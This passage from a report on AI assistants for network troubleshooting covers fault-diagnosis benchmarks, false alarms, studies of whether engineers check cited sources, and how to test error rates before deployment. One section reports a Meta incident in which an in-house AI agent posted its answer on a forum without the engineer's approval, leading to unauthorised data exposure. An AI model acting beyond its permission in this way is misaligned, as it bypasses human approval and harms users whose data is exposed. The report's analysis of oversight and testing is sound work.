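| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 47.6% | 88.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code | 34.9% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Max in HermesAgent | 25.4% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in HermesAgent | 17.5% | 26.9% |

Only one expert attempted each task, taking 40 to 60 minutes, so the human figures are approximate. Even so, GPT-5.5 scored more than 30 percentage points below the experts on faults. The ranking of the models is less certain because each ran in a different agent program or with different settings. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on faults ranged from 15.1% to 21.4% across three such programs.

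The strict marking makes the agents look worse than an engineer might find them. GPT-5.5 got 66 fault tasks wrong. It missed at least one of several causes in 28 of them, chose the wrong kind of cause in 23, and blamed the wrong device or part in 13. A port that somebody has switched off is an ordinary fault, but no agent got more than 10.7% of the tasks with this fault completely right, probably because they involved about two ports each on average. An engineer who is told about only one of two ports has a useful lead, but may close the ticket with the other port still off.

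GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% of fault tasks that involved one vendor and one type of device, and 39.1% of tasks that involved several vendors or types of device. The two groups contained different tasks, so the mix of equipment may not be the only reason for the gap. A cleaner comparison used the same 19 tasks under two conditions. GPT-5.5 solved 36.8% of them when the most direct diagnostic command was unavailable and it had to infer the fault from other evidence, and 73.7% when the researchers made the direct evidence available. Access to live equipment therefore helps most when it includes the particular command that reveals the fault, but models differ in how much they depend on that command. Sonnet 5.5 solved 73.7% of the tasks under both conditions.

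Yan and colleagues also recorded which checks the experts considered necessary for each diagnosis. GPT-5.5 missed at least one of those checks in 47 of its 60 fully correct fault diagnoses, and overall it carried out about 60% of the necessary checks. Some of the 47 may be unsupported answers that happened to be right, while others may rest on sound reasoning from different observations, since the test allows for only one route to each diagnosis. An engineer would want to know which kind of answer the agent had given before restarting a router on its advice.

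CTBench replays recorded output from real devices, so an agent can't change anything or watch a fault develop. Like NIKA, it contains no healthy networks among its fault tasks.

### Later models and false alarms

Hè's experiment used stronger models than FaulT-Bench did. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 examined 96 incidents adapted from NIKA and 40 healthy networks. Without extra help, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 reported a fault on almost every healthy network.

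This is much worse than the 11% to 24% in FaulT-Bench, even though the models are newer. The set-up may explain the difference. Hè's larger emulated network has 1,191 devices, so an agent has far more harmless oddities to find. The agent also had no technical ticket with a specific claim to disprove, which makes its task closer to the vague reports that Claude Code handled so badly. Whatever the cause, the result is a poor sign for using agents to monitor networks around the clock, when most of what they see will be healthy. Even at Claude Code's false-alarm rate of 11%, an agent that inspected a network 100 times and met one real fault would also raise about 11 false alarms.

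Hè and Apostolaki then gave the agents a tool called TypoNet. A language model writes logical rules that describe how the network behaves, and a second component tries to refute each rule with evidence from the network. A conventional program called a solver then reasons with the rules that survive. With this tool, false alarms fell by between a half and two thirds. The F1 score for locating faults rose from 0.67 to 0.76 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 0.41 to 0.51 for Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol's gain depended on the rules being right. Randomly shuffled rules lowered its score to 0.55, while the correct rules as plain text raised it to 0.71, and the solver accounted for the remaining rise to 0.76.

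If unaided agents raised false alarms on nearly every healthy network, agents with TypoNet must still have done so on roughly a third to a half. Hè and Apostolaki call their results preliminary.

None of these studies tested the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and the other flagship models of November 2026. The Tokyo chatbot and NIKA's tests used models from 2025, and the most recent model in any of the experiments is Sonnet 5.5, from September 2026. Newer models may well find more faults, since GPT-5 did much better than GPT-5-mini. There is less reason to expect over-diagnosis to disappear by itself, given how GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 behaved.

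### A trial in an operations centre

Emulated networks can't reproduce faults that appear only at high speed or on special hardware, and tickets written by researchers may not resemble those of real users. A trial in a working operations centre could avoid both problems. It could begin with a silent stage that measures accuracy at no risk to the network. The assistant would receive each real ticket and could read documents and device states, but nobody would see its diagnosis until engineers had closed the ticket. Reviewers would then compare the engineers' findings with the assistant's.

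A second stage would test whether the assistant helps engineers. The centre would assign tickets at random to engineers working without it, with a version that searches documents, or with a version that can also read from devices. This would supply the controlled comparison that the Tokyo figures lack. Engineers would write down their diagnosis before changing anything. Reviewers who did not know which version, if any, the engineer had used would later determine the cause from the repair and whether the problem came back. They would need particular care with tickets closed as "no fault found", because some faults come and go.

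The results should report missed faults and false alarms separately, along with repair time and any changes to equipment that was working properly. A single accuracy figure would not show whether an assistant found more faults simply by reporting more of everything.

Such a trial would have to be large. Detecting a fall in over-diagnosis from 10% to 5% with 80% probability takes about 435 healthy-network tickets in each group. If a fifth of all tickets were false reports, the two groups would need about 4,350 tickets in total, which a centre that handles 200 a week would take about five months to collect. By then a newer model would probably be available. *Continual Benchmarking of LLM-Based Systems on Networking Operations* (2025), a conference poster from ETH Zurich, proposes a modular set of tests for tracking such systems over time. A centre could build its own tests from the trial's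 tickets, including the false reports, and run each new model on them before letting engineers use it.

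## Whether engineers check an answer before acting on it

A false alarm from a troubleshooting assistant does no damage if the engineer looks into it before changing anything. Developers attach sources so that people can check the answers, and under official guidance, a person should be able to step in. Both safeguards work only if somebody reads the evidence and knows enough to recognise a mistake. Critics of these assistants think people usually won't do this. Defenders reply that engineers work with tests, approvals and professional habits that ordinary chatbot users don't have.

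### Two wrong answers in March 2026

Amazon's retail website had several outages within about a week in early March. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a *Financial Times* count of four serious incidents, one of which kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. Amazon says that in one of the incidents it reviewed, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon does not say which outage this was or what the advice was.

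Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI". It says an engineering team made an error and the company's systems let the effects spread further than they should have. It adds that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. Press reports describe a wider problem. The *Financial Times* saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages, and the earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back months. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, had told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to critical changes. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) also relays a report that junior engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies this and says the *Financial Times* has corrected some of its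 first claims.

Amazon is probably right that better containment would have limited the damage. But "unrelated to AI" is hard to reconcile with its own description, in which the engineer followed an AI tool's advice.

At Meta, an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, although only the engineer should have seen it. An employee then acted on the answer, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff could see company and user data that they had no permission to view. The Information first reported this, based on an internal incident report.

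In The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent had only given bad advice, which a person could also have done. Clayton said the employee knew the answer came from a bot because of a disclaimer in the footer, and that had the engineer "known better, or did other checks, this would have been avoided". The Verge objects that a person might have tested the advice further before sharing it. Clayton's point about people is fair, but the rest of the reply shows that Meta depended on a check that nobody made, even with the disclaimer.

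Neither company has published the advice itself, so the table can show only which checks had a reasonable chance of catching it.

| Check | Amazon: advice from an old wiki | Meta: answer on a forum |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the source exists | Finds nothing wrong, because the wiki is real | The reports mention no source |
| Compare the advice with the source | Catches the error only if the tool went beyond what the page states | The reports mention no source |
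| Compare the source with the current system | Catches the error | The reports mention no source |
| Ask a second person to approve the answer | Works if that person knows the page is out of date | Works if that person knows the subject |
| Test the change first | Probably catches the error, if the test copy is up to date | Catches the error if the test lists who can see the data before and after |

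A citation to the Amazon wiki page would have been genuine, and it might have made the advice look more reliable. Several experiments have measured this effect.

### What a citation does to trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 303 people recruited online. Each participant asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own through a website and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants were randomly assigned to see no citations, one or five. Some saw citations found by a web search on the answer, while others saw unrelated citations taken from earlier participants' questions.

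Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that even random citations raise trust, but their figures only weakly support this. By their figures, a relevant citation added about 0.39 points and a random one about 0.13. With roughly a thousand ratings in each group, chance could easily produce a gain as small as 0.13.

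The website recorded when participants moved the mouse over a citation, which displayed the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%, and more than half of the participants who saw citations never did it. Answers whose random citations a participant had checked scored 7.55, no better than answers without citations. Seeing the address may therefore be enough to remove the higher score that an irrelevant citation gives an answer, though participants may also have been more likely to check answers they already doubted. Participants who had uncovered a random citation still trusted the next few answers as much as before.

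Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on nine subjects such as inflation and vaccines. Adding links raised trust in the answers, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. Participants who saw links clicked more and spent longer on the answers than those who saw none, so the links prompted some checking, but evidently too little for participants to tell good links from bad ones.

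The experiment varied the links but not the text of the answers. A correct answer can have a broken link, so the experiment doesn't show that links make people believe false statements. Two other studies compared correct and incorrect answers, with more encouraging results. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people less likely to rely on incorrect answers and more likely to rely on correct ones. The researchers presume that junk sources or broken links would not help. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a data analysis chatbot whose citations each opened the exact steps behind a claim. Incorrect claims seemed less accurate to participants with these citations than with program code or no explanation.

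Together, the experiments suggest that a source protects a reader from a wrong answer when it is relevant, is easy to open and contradicts that answer. An out-of-date source, like the release 5 guide to the Q40, doesn't contradict the wrong answer, and opening it may even increase the reader's trust.

### How often people open the source

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. Even though their task was to judge accuracy, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of each assistant's references. They paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% and clicking 12%. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5.

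The figures are lower still outside the laboratory. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used records of people's ordinary browsing. Only 1% of visits to a page with an AI Overview led to a click on one of the Overview's cited sources, though the researchers counted only the first three links. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview. Most of these searches probably had little at stake, but the summaries seem to have replaced some of the reading people would otherwise have done.

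Users who compared answers from search assistants in *Search Arena* (2025) preferred those with more citations. Developers who tune a product to please users will therefore tend to add more links, whether or not anyone opens them. The tests of citation support showed that many linked pages do not establish the statements they are cited for.

To catch a wrong answer from its source, a reader has to open the source and recognise the error. If engineers opened 12% of sources and recognised every error in them, they would still miss 88% of wrong answers. They may do better, because people are more likely to open a source when an answer looks odd, but an out-of-date frame limit does not look odd.

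### Engineers, programmers and researchers

None of those participants was repairing a network. Programming is closer to that work, and studies of programmers show mixed results. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) found that developers often "trust but verify", treating the assistant's suggestions as drafts to review and change. Their caution depended on how well they knew the task. They were most sceptical of suggestions for tasks they knew but could not do fluently, such as connecting to a database, and sometimes hesitated over correct ones. They seem to have accepted suggestions more readily when a task was very familiar or very unfamiliar. If network engineers behave the same way, they will check least on equipment they have never worked with, where they are also least able to spot an error without checking.

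In the focus groups for *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students said they went ahead with answers they could not follow, even though they knew the answers might be wrong. When asked about verification, one participant described asking a second AI model the same question, which "kept giving similar answers". Agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is correct when both were trained on the same out-of-date pages.

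Habits also change as people get used to an assistant. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed the same developers twice. They described asking an assistant first about errors and technical details, where they used to try a search engine or the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. By the second survey, some called it their first source of information. They also described moving from writing code to supervising it. An engineer who reads three forum posts about an error will sometimes notice that they disagree, but loses that accidental check when relying on a single answer from an assistant.

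The best figures on checking references come from *GhostCite*, which surveyed researchers and analysed 94 of the 97 responses. Thirty-nine respondents (41.5%) said they copied reference entries into their papers without checking them. The habit is older than chatbots, since most respondents took their entries from Google Scholar. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 13 (17.3%) said they had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. These self-reports probably understate the problem, because few people like to admit to it.

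Knowing about the problem does not seem to be enough to make people check. About three quarters of the respondents called invented references a major problem or a critical crisis, and 41.3% of the AI users encountered them often or very often. A second reader did not help much either. Among the 30 respondents who reviewed other people's papers, 76.7% did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected an invented one. More than nine in ten respondents held authors responsible for the accuracy of citations. A reviewer who believes this has little reason to check, and a senior engineer could similarly approve a change on the assumption that a junior one has read the manual. At Optus, three engineers reviewed the faulty choice of procedure and missed the problem.

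Psychologists call deferring too much to a machine *automation bias*. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem the machine did not flag. Sources can help with errors of commission but do little about errors of omission, because a missing step has no citation to check.

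### When checking is worth the trouble

Skipping a check is not always careless. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025) gives a simple rule, which is to check when the expected loss avoided is greater than the cost of checking. Its example of automation bias is a mobile network in which a faulty alarm leads to the immediate shutdown of cells, the areas served by individual antennas, without anyone confirming the alarm. The loss avoided can be broken down further:

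loss avoided = chance the answer is wrong × chance the check reveals it × loss from acting on it

Suppose an engineer is repairing an outage, the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, and reading the source would reveal 80% of its errors. If a wrong command would add two hours to the outage, checking would save an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 120 = 4.8 minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile if a link opens the right clause and the engineer can read it in two minutes. If the link opens the front page of a 300-page manual and finding the clause takes 15 minutes, checking is worthwhile only if a wrong command would add more than about six hours, which could well happen on a network that carries emergency calls. However, the engineer feels the 15-minute delay immediately, while other people bear most of the harm from a longer outage.

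*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which participants engaged more with a task when checking the AI took less effort or when more was at stake. It also cites a review which found that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Linking to the exact clause, with its heading and notes, is therefore probably the most useful improvement a developer can make. The researchers who studied the data analysis chatbot likewise think that citations worked better than program code because participants could get at the steps and results more easily.

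Engineers have less time to check an answer during an outage. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that AI advice improved performance on average, but that time pressure appeared to make the harm from automation bias more severe than the lack of time alone would explain. The researchers caution that they used a countdown, while doctors usually feel pressure from the number of cases. This difference matters less for network engineers, because an outage with customers waiting is rather like a countdown.

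With a visible date and release number, the Amazon engineer might have noticed that the wiki page was old. Nobody appears to have measured whether engineers act on such labels. A date also can't establish whether a page is right, because a page from 2021 may still be correct and a recent one may cover the wrong release.

**Signs of uncertainty.** Showing how certain a model is can make people trust an answer less without making them check it. Li and Aral tested colour highlighting that marked parts of an answer as more or less certain. Trust fell, even when some of the text was marked as highly certain, but participants also clicked less and spent less time evaluating the answer. In a study cited by *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), highlighting words according to the probability the model assigned them did not change programmers' behaviour.

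The same paper and *Trusting the Tool* both cite experiments in which people over-relied on AI less when they had to work on a problem before seeing its answer, though this took more effort. An engineer could write down a suspected cause before reading the assistant's diagnosis. This method suits troubleshooting better than looking things up, since someone who asks for a frame limit usually has no figure of their own to write down first.

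**Expertise.** Knowledge helps people recognise an error, but it doesn't necessarily make them suspicious. In Li and Aral's experiment, participants who had worked in technology trusted AI answers more than others did. However, links raised their trust less, so references may be less likely to persuade them.

Most of these findings come from studies of students, paid volunteers or doctors, and many concern trust or clicks rather than mistakes that reached a working system. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that the best way to present sources is still unclear and that much of the research uses general knowledge questions. Few of the studies measure both whether people open a source and whether they understand it.

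### What field data would settle it

Studies of assistants for engineers rarely show whether the engineers check an answer before acting on it. *ARGUS* (2026) describes an assistant that sends on-call engineers a summary of an incident, with a source for each piece of evidence and a confidence label. Its researchers graded ten of the summaries and interviewed six engineers about how useful and fast they found the assistant. Neither the grading nor the interviews would show whether the engineers would have noticed a wrong diagnosis. In Tokyo, Nakamura and Eguchi analysed 815 chat threads to learn how helpful their chatbot was and what engineers used it for, but this doesn't show what the engineers checked before they acted.

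An operator could collect much of the missing data from its own logs. For each answer that leads to a change, the logs would need to record whether the engineer opened the cited page and for how long, whether the engineer ran a test, and whether anyone later reversed the change. Comparing quiet days with outages would show how much less engineers check under pressure. Staff should know about the logging, and managers should not use it to discipline individuals, or engineers will learn to open pages without reading them.

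The operator can't tell from logs how many errors engineers would catch, because nobody knows which answers were wrong until something breaks. To measure this, the operator would have to plant errors during drills on an emulated network. Some of the wrong answers would cite an invented document, some a real page that does not support the figure, and some a real page for an old release. Half of the engineers, chosen at random, would get links to the exact clause with the release displayed, and the rest would get links to whole documents. Some drills would have a time limit. Most answers in each drill should be correct, so that engineers don't start to suspect everything, and the results should include how often engineers rejected a correct answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of errors caught, the study would need about 170 planted errors in each group.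 A team the size of Tokyo's could reach that number if each engineer saw three or four, though a careful study would use more, because decisions by the same engineer tend to be similar.

If engineers caught nearly all of the planted errors, including the out-of-date pages, even under time pressure, then sources and human approval would work as a safeguard. If they caught the invented documents but missed the out-of-date pages, software would have to check that each document matched the device's release. If they caught few errors of any kind, an operator could not count a human reader as a safeguard, and would have to rely on automatic tests or keep the assistant away from decisions where a mistake could hurt someone.

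## What error rate would be acceptable, and how it could be shown

Even engineers who check carefully will act on some wrong answers, so an operator that adopts an assistant has to decide how many it can tolerate. Some people would accept any assistant that reduces engineers' mistakes. Others want a limit based on the harm a mistake could do, regardless of how often people and manuals are wrong.

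In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note that surgeons fail fairly often at some tasks, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. But they also think that where engineers set numerical limits for other risks, they should set them for software too. A well-known limit for critical aircraft systems is one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, that limit still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

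### How often people are wrong

Experts had a failure rate of 19% in the telecom test by Yan and colleagues, which gives a rough human baseline for network faults. The marking was strict, so this figure probably overstates how often an expert would leave a real fault unrepaired. It is still high by the standards of safety engineering. The loosest limit in IEC 61508 for safety functions that act on demand is one failure in ten, according to *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015).

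A fixed limit on wrong answers would rule out human experts too if it applied to them as well as to language models. Operators can tolerate experts' mistakes because tests, colleagues and the equipment expose many of them. It makes more sense to limit how many wrong answers reach working equipment than how many are given.

For questions about manuals, an operator can measure its own baseline by giving engineers the same questions with and without the assistant, under the same time limit. If they get 5% wrong with manuals alone and 3% wrong with the assistant, about 1,500 questions in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The operator should also sort the mistakes by severity, because an assistant could reduce mistakes overall but cause more of the rare ones that cut off a hospital.

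### An error budget

An operator can work out how accurate an assistant needs to be from three numbers:

wrong answers acted on per day = questions per day × share answered wrongly × share of wrong answers not caught

In a hypothetical case, engineers ask the assistant 200 questions a day, it gets 5% of them wrong, and the engineers catch 80% of the wrong answers. They then act on 200 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 2 wrong answers a day.

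Now suppose the operator can accept an average of only one missed wrong answer in 30 days, with the same checking. The engineers ask 6,000 questions in that time and miss a fifth of the wrong answers, so the assistant can get only five of the 6,000 wrong. That is about 0.083%, a sixtieth of the original rate. Even at that rate, there is about a 26% chance that the engineers will miss two or more wrong answers in any 30 days.

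The acceptable error rate depends heavily on how many wrong answers engineers catch. If they caught 99%, they could use an assistant that was wrong 1.7% of the time, but if they caught only half, they would need one that was wrong just 0.033% of the time. The 80% catch rate is probably generous, given how seldom people opened sources in experiments.

The allowance of one in 30 days is also invented, but an operator could derive its own from the harm that wrong answers would cause. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the Bell system's telephone switches reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. If engineers acted on one wrong answer a month, and one in a hundred of those answers caused a two-hour outage, the resulting downtime would average 12 × 0.01 × 120 = 14.4 minutes a year, almost five times what the requirement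 allowed.

Meeting a limit may not be enough either, because safety engineers often have to show that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that they have made every further reduction that is worth its cost. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring reliability is important for showing this, and that people who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. An operator whose assistant met the 0.083% limit would still have reason to add links to exact clauses if they cost little.

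### How many questions show that a rate is low enough

If an assistant's true error rate is p, the chance that it answers n independent questions without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a perfect test, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

An assistant with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of such a clean run. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. The upper limit rises to about 4.7/n if the assistant makes one error and about 6.3/n if it makes two. The table shows roughly how many questions a test needs at 95% confidence.

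| Error rate to rule out | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.083% (one in 1,200) | 3,600 | 5,700 | 7,600 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

Ladkin and Littlewood give the same figures for a test without errors, and they say 99% confidence requires about one and a half times as many questions.

A good assistant can easily fail such a test. With a true error rate of 0.02%, about a quarter of the limit, it would have only a 49% chance of answering 3,600 questions without an error. A test of 5,700 questions that allows one error would raise its chance of passing to 68%. The operator has to set the number of questions and allowed errors before the test starts. If it extends the test each time an error turns up, it will pass bad assistants more than 5% of the time.

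A pass is also less reassuring than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should expect only even odds of it running for another 1,000 without failing. Similarly, after 3,600 correct answers there would be roughly even odds of an error in the next 3,600, which is 18 days' worth of questions.

Marking the answers would take most of the time. At ten seconds an answer, an assistant could finish 3,600 questions in ten hours. A specialist who spent ten minutes checking each answer would need 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. OpenAI replaced September's GPT-6 Astra with a newer version in mid-November, so a specialist working alone could easily still be marking when the company replaced the model.

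### Where testing runs out

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered flight software that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy on test would take more than a million years, on average, to fail once. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. They concluded that statistical testing could not demonstrate such reliability.

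Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough, even for that limit. An assistant that gets a question every few minutes and answers in seconds is closer to this case than to flight software. However, Butler and Finelli warn that testers must also decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

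How hard it is to show that an assistant is acceptable therefore depends on how strict the limit is. Suppose the same operator could accept its engineers acting on only one wrong answer in ten years. They would ask 730,000 questions in that time, and the assistant could get only five wrong. Showing this would take about 438,000 questions without an error, or about 36 years of one specialist's work.

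Correcting mistakes and testing again does not avoid the problem. In one military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, almost twelve times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold, because the common faults had been removed first. A correction can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence in the correction except another long run without failures. This is a serious obstacle for a language model, since extra training that corrects one answer may change many others.

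Using a second model as a check may help less than it seems. If two assistants each get 5% of questions wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.25%. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program. On a million test inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two assistants that learned from the same outdated pages could both be wrong on almost 5% of questions.

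*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most critical level, but acknowledges that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject a single numerical limit on the reliability that can be shown for all software. They say the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. They add that faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical, so doubts about the test itself now matter more, including whether its answer key is right. If 1% of the answers in a key for 3,600 questions were wrong, the key would contain 36 faulty entries, in a test meant to rule out an error rate that would produce three errors on average.

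### When a perfect score does not count

The 3/n rule assumes that the test questions are a fair sample of the questions engineers will ask. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of test inputs must be identical to the mix in future use, because even one new kind of input can cause failures. An assistant could do well on precise technical tickets and then fail on the vague ones that raised false alarms in earlier tests. Drawing test questions at random from the operator's records would reduce this risk.

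The test conditions matter as well as the questions. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. A test of an assistant should likewise include a failure of its document search, in case it starts answering from memory.

Errors must also be independent. Suppose the 3,600 questions come from 60 manuals, and the assistant tends to get everything in a manual right or everything wrong. The test then contains little more than 60 separate pieces of evidence, and a perfect score rules out only error rates above about 5%.

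Asking the same question many times does not solve this. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. The report also compares two kinds of puzzle on which models averaged about 83%. On puzzles about tables of data, a model's results for any one question were more consistent than on the other kind, but they varied more from question to question. Repeating a question would therefore add less information on these puzzles than asking a new one.

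A test of 3,600 questions is enough only if the testers notice every error. If they noticed only 80% of wrong answers, the test would need 4,500. Ladkin and Littlewood also require software to begin each run in the same state, but a chat assistant may carry over mistakes from earlier in the conversation. A test that opens a new chat for every question is therefore weak evidence of how often the assistant errs later in a conversation, for example on the twentieth question during a night of repairs.

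Finally, the chance of an error must stay constant, so a result lapses when the model, its instructions or the manuals change.

### Proposals so far

*A Holistic View of AI-driven Network Incident Management* (Hamadanian, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) is an early proposal by researchers at Microsoft and MIT for assistants that help engineers handle network incidents. The researchers interviewed engineers with at least five years' experience and arrived at three requirements. An assistant should work step by step, testing each hypothesis before moving to the next. It should be reliable and safe, so that it does not make an incident worse, and it should adapt as the network changes. The researchers knew of no automated assistant that met all three requirements.

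In the researchers' design, engineers approve each step, although they may approve low-risk suggestions in advance if the assistant's confidence is high. The researchers would judge an assistant by how quickly engineers contain incidents and by the harm its mistakes cause. Ideally, the operator would assign incidents at random to engineers with and without the assistant. Replaying old incidents takes fewer resources, but if the assistant proposes a different remedy from the one engineers used, the replay cannot show what that remedy would have done.

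The paper defines the requirement by the harm a mistake could cause, and sets no numerical error limit that an operator could test. In an earlier version, Hamadanian and colleagues wrote that operators need to be sure an assistant won't make a $100 million mistake on its first day. The final version warns only against "expensive mistakes".

Two more detailed proposals from July 2026 are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the IETF, which develops internet standards. In *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop*, Cui, Xing and Zhang (2026) propose that software check the format of every configuration before an engineer reviews it. The system would record the model, the instructions, the versions of the documents it retrieved, the engineer's decision and the final command. It would also show a confidence score, though the researchers consider such scores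 insufficient on their own.

In *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Agents in Network Operations*, Contreras (2026), writing for the telecom company Telefónica, proposes that testers define success before they start, repeat each test, and include incomplete or conflicting information. He sets no pass mark, and one of his measures counts a type of task as handled if the agent succeeds at it at least once, which is too lenient for work where a single failure matters.

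Operators can't easily borrow results from existing tests. *From fragmented benchmarks to an interoperable format for evaluating network LLM agents* (Du, 2026) points out that these tests use incompatible formats and measures. Standards bodies are also looking at how AI performs after deployment. CADE's *ITU adopts standard for monitoring AI systems in telecom networks* reports that in January 2026 the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, approved a recommendation on monitoring the performance, reliability and long-term accuracy of AI in telecom networks. Researchers at NIST also see a growing need to monitor AI systems in real use.

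### What an acceptance standard could contain

A single limit for all 200 daily questions would be too strict for most of them and too loose for a few. The next table divides the questions by risk. All the allowances are invented, and we again assume that engineers catch 80% of wrong answers.

| | Explaining a term or command | Advising on a fault or change | Advising on a step that could injure someone |
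|---|---|---|---|
| Questions a day | 150 | 45 | 5 |
| Wrong answers acted on | One a day | One in 30 days | One in ten years |
| Limit on wrong answers | 3.3% | 0.37% | 0.027% |
| Test size with no errors | 90 | 810 | About 11,000 |
| Time to collect real questions | Less than a day | 18 days | Six years |

Explanations would be easy to test. For advice on faults and changes, testers would have to mark 810 answers, which would take about 135 hours. A large operator could do this for each new model. For steps that could injure someone, a test would need so many real questions that the assistant would be obsolete long before the operator had collected them. Testers could write thousands of questions themselves, but would struggle to show that these resembled real ones. The difficulty of showing that the models are accurate enough supports the security agencies' view that language models should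 stay out of safety decisions, and it would do so even if they were.

The next table lists what a standard could require besides a limit on wrong answers, and the failure each requirement addresses. Items marked as inferences follow from failures in the studies and incidents, not from a published proposal for a standard.

| Requirement | Uses | Failure it addresses | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on wrong answers, set before the test | All | The operator chooses a pass mark to suit the result | Contreras for setting criteria first; limits by risk are an inference |
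| A separate score for abstention | All | The assistant meets the limit by declining most questions | Kalai and colleagues for scoring abstention; a separate pass mark is an inference |
| A separate score for support by the correct version of a source | All | The assistant accurately cites an old manual | Inference |
| Questions with no answer, and healthy networks | All, with healthy networks for advice on faults | The assistant invents a command or a fault | Inference, drawing on the tests by Tseng and colleagues |
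| Vague and incomplete questions | All | The assistant does well only on tidy questions | Contreras |
| Automatic checks before human review | Changes and steps that could injure someone | An engineer approves an invalid configuration | Cui and colleagues |
| A new test after each change to the model, instructions or documents | All, with the full test for advice | An old result conceals a new weakness | Inference from Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions |
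| Logs of sources, versions and decisions | All | Nobody can trace a wrong answer or find who else received it | Cui and colleagues for the logs |

Assistants differ in how often they decline to answer, so the results should show wrong answers both as a share of all questions, the figure used in the error budget, and as a share of the answers given.

For steps that could injure someone, adding a safeguard to the engineers' own checking would make the proof easier. Suppose every answer about such a step must pass a verifier that misses only 1% of the wrong answers that the engineers miss. The limit on the assistant's error rate then rises from 0.027% to 2.7%, and a test of about 110 questions could show that the assistant meets it. Another 300 planted mistakes, all caught, would show at 95% confidence that the verifier misses no more than 1%. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, Bishop's *Does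 Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* also accounts for outside safeguards when calculating an upper limit on expected accidents.

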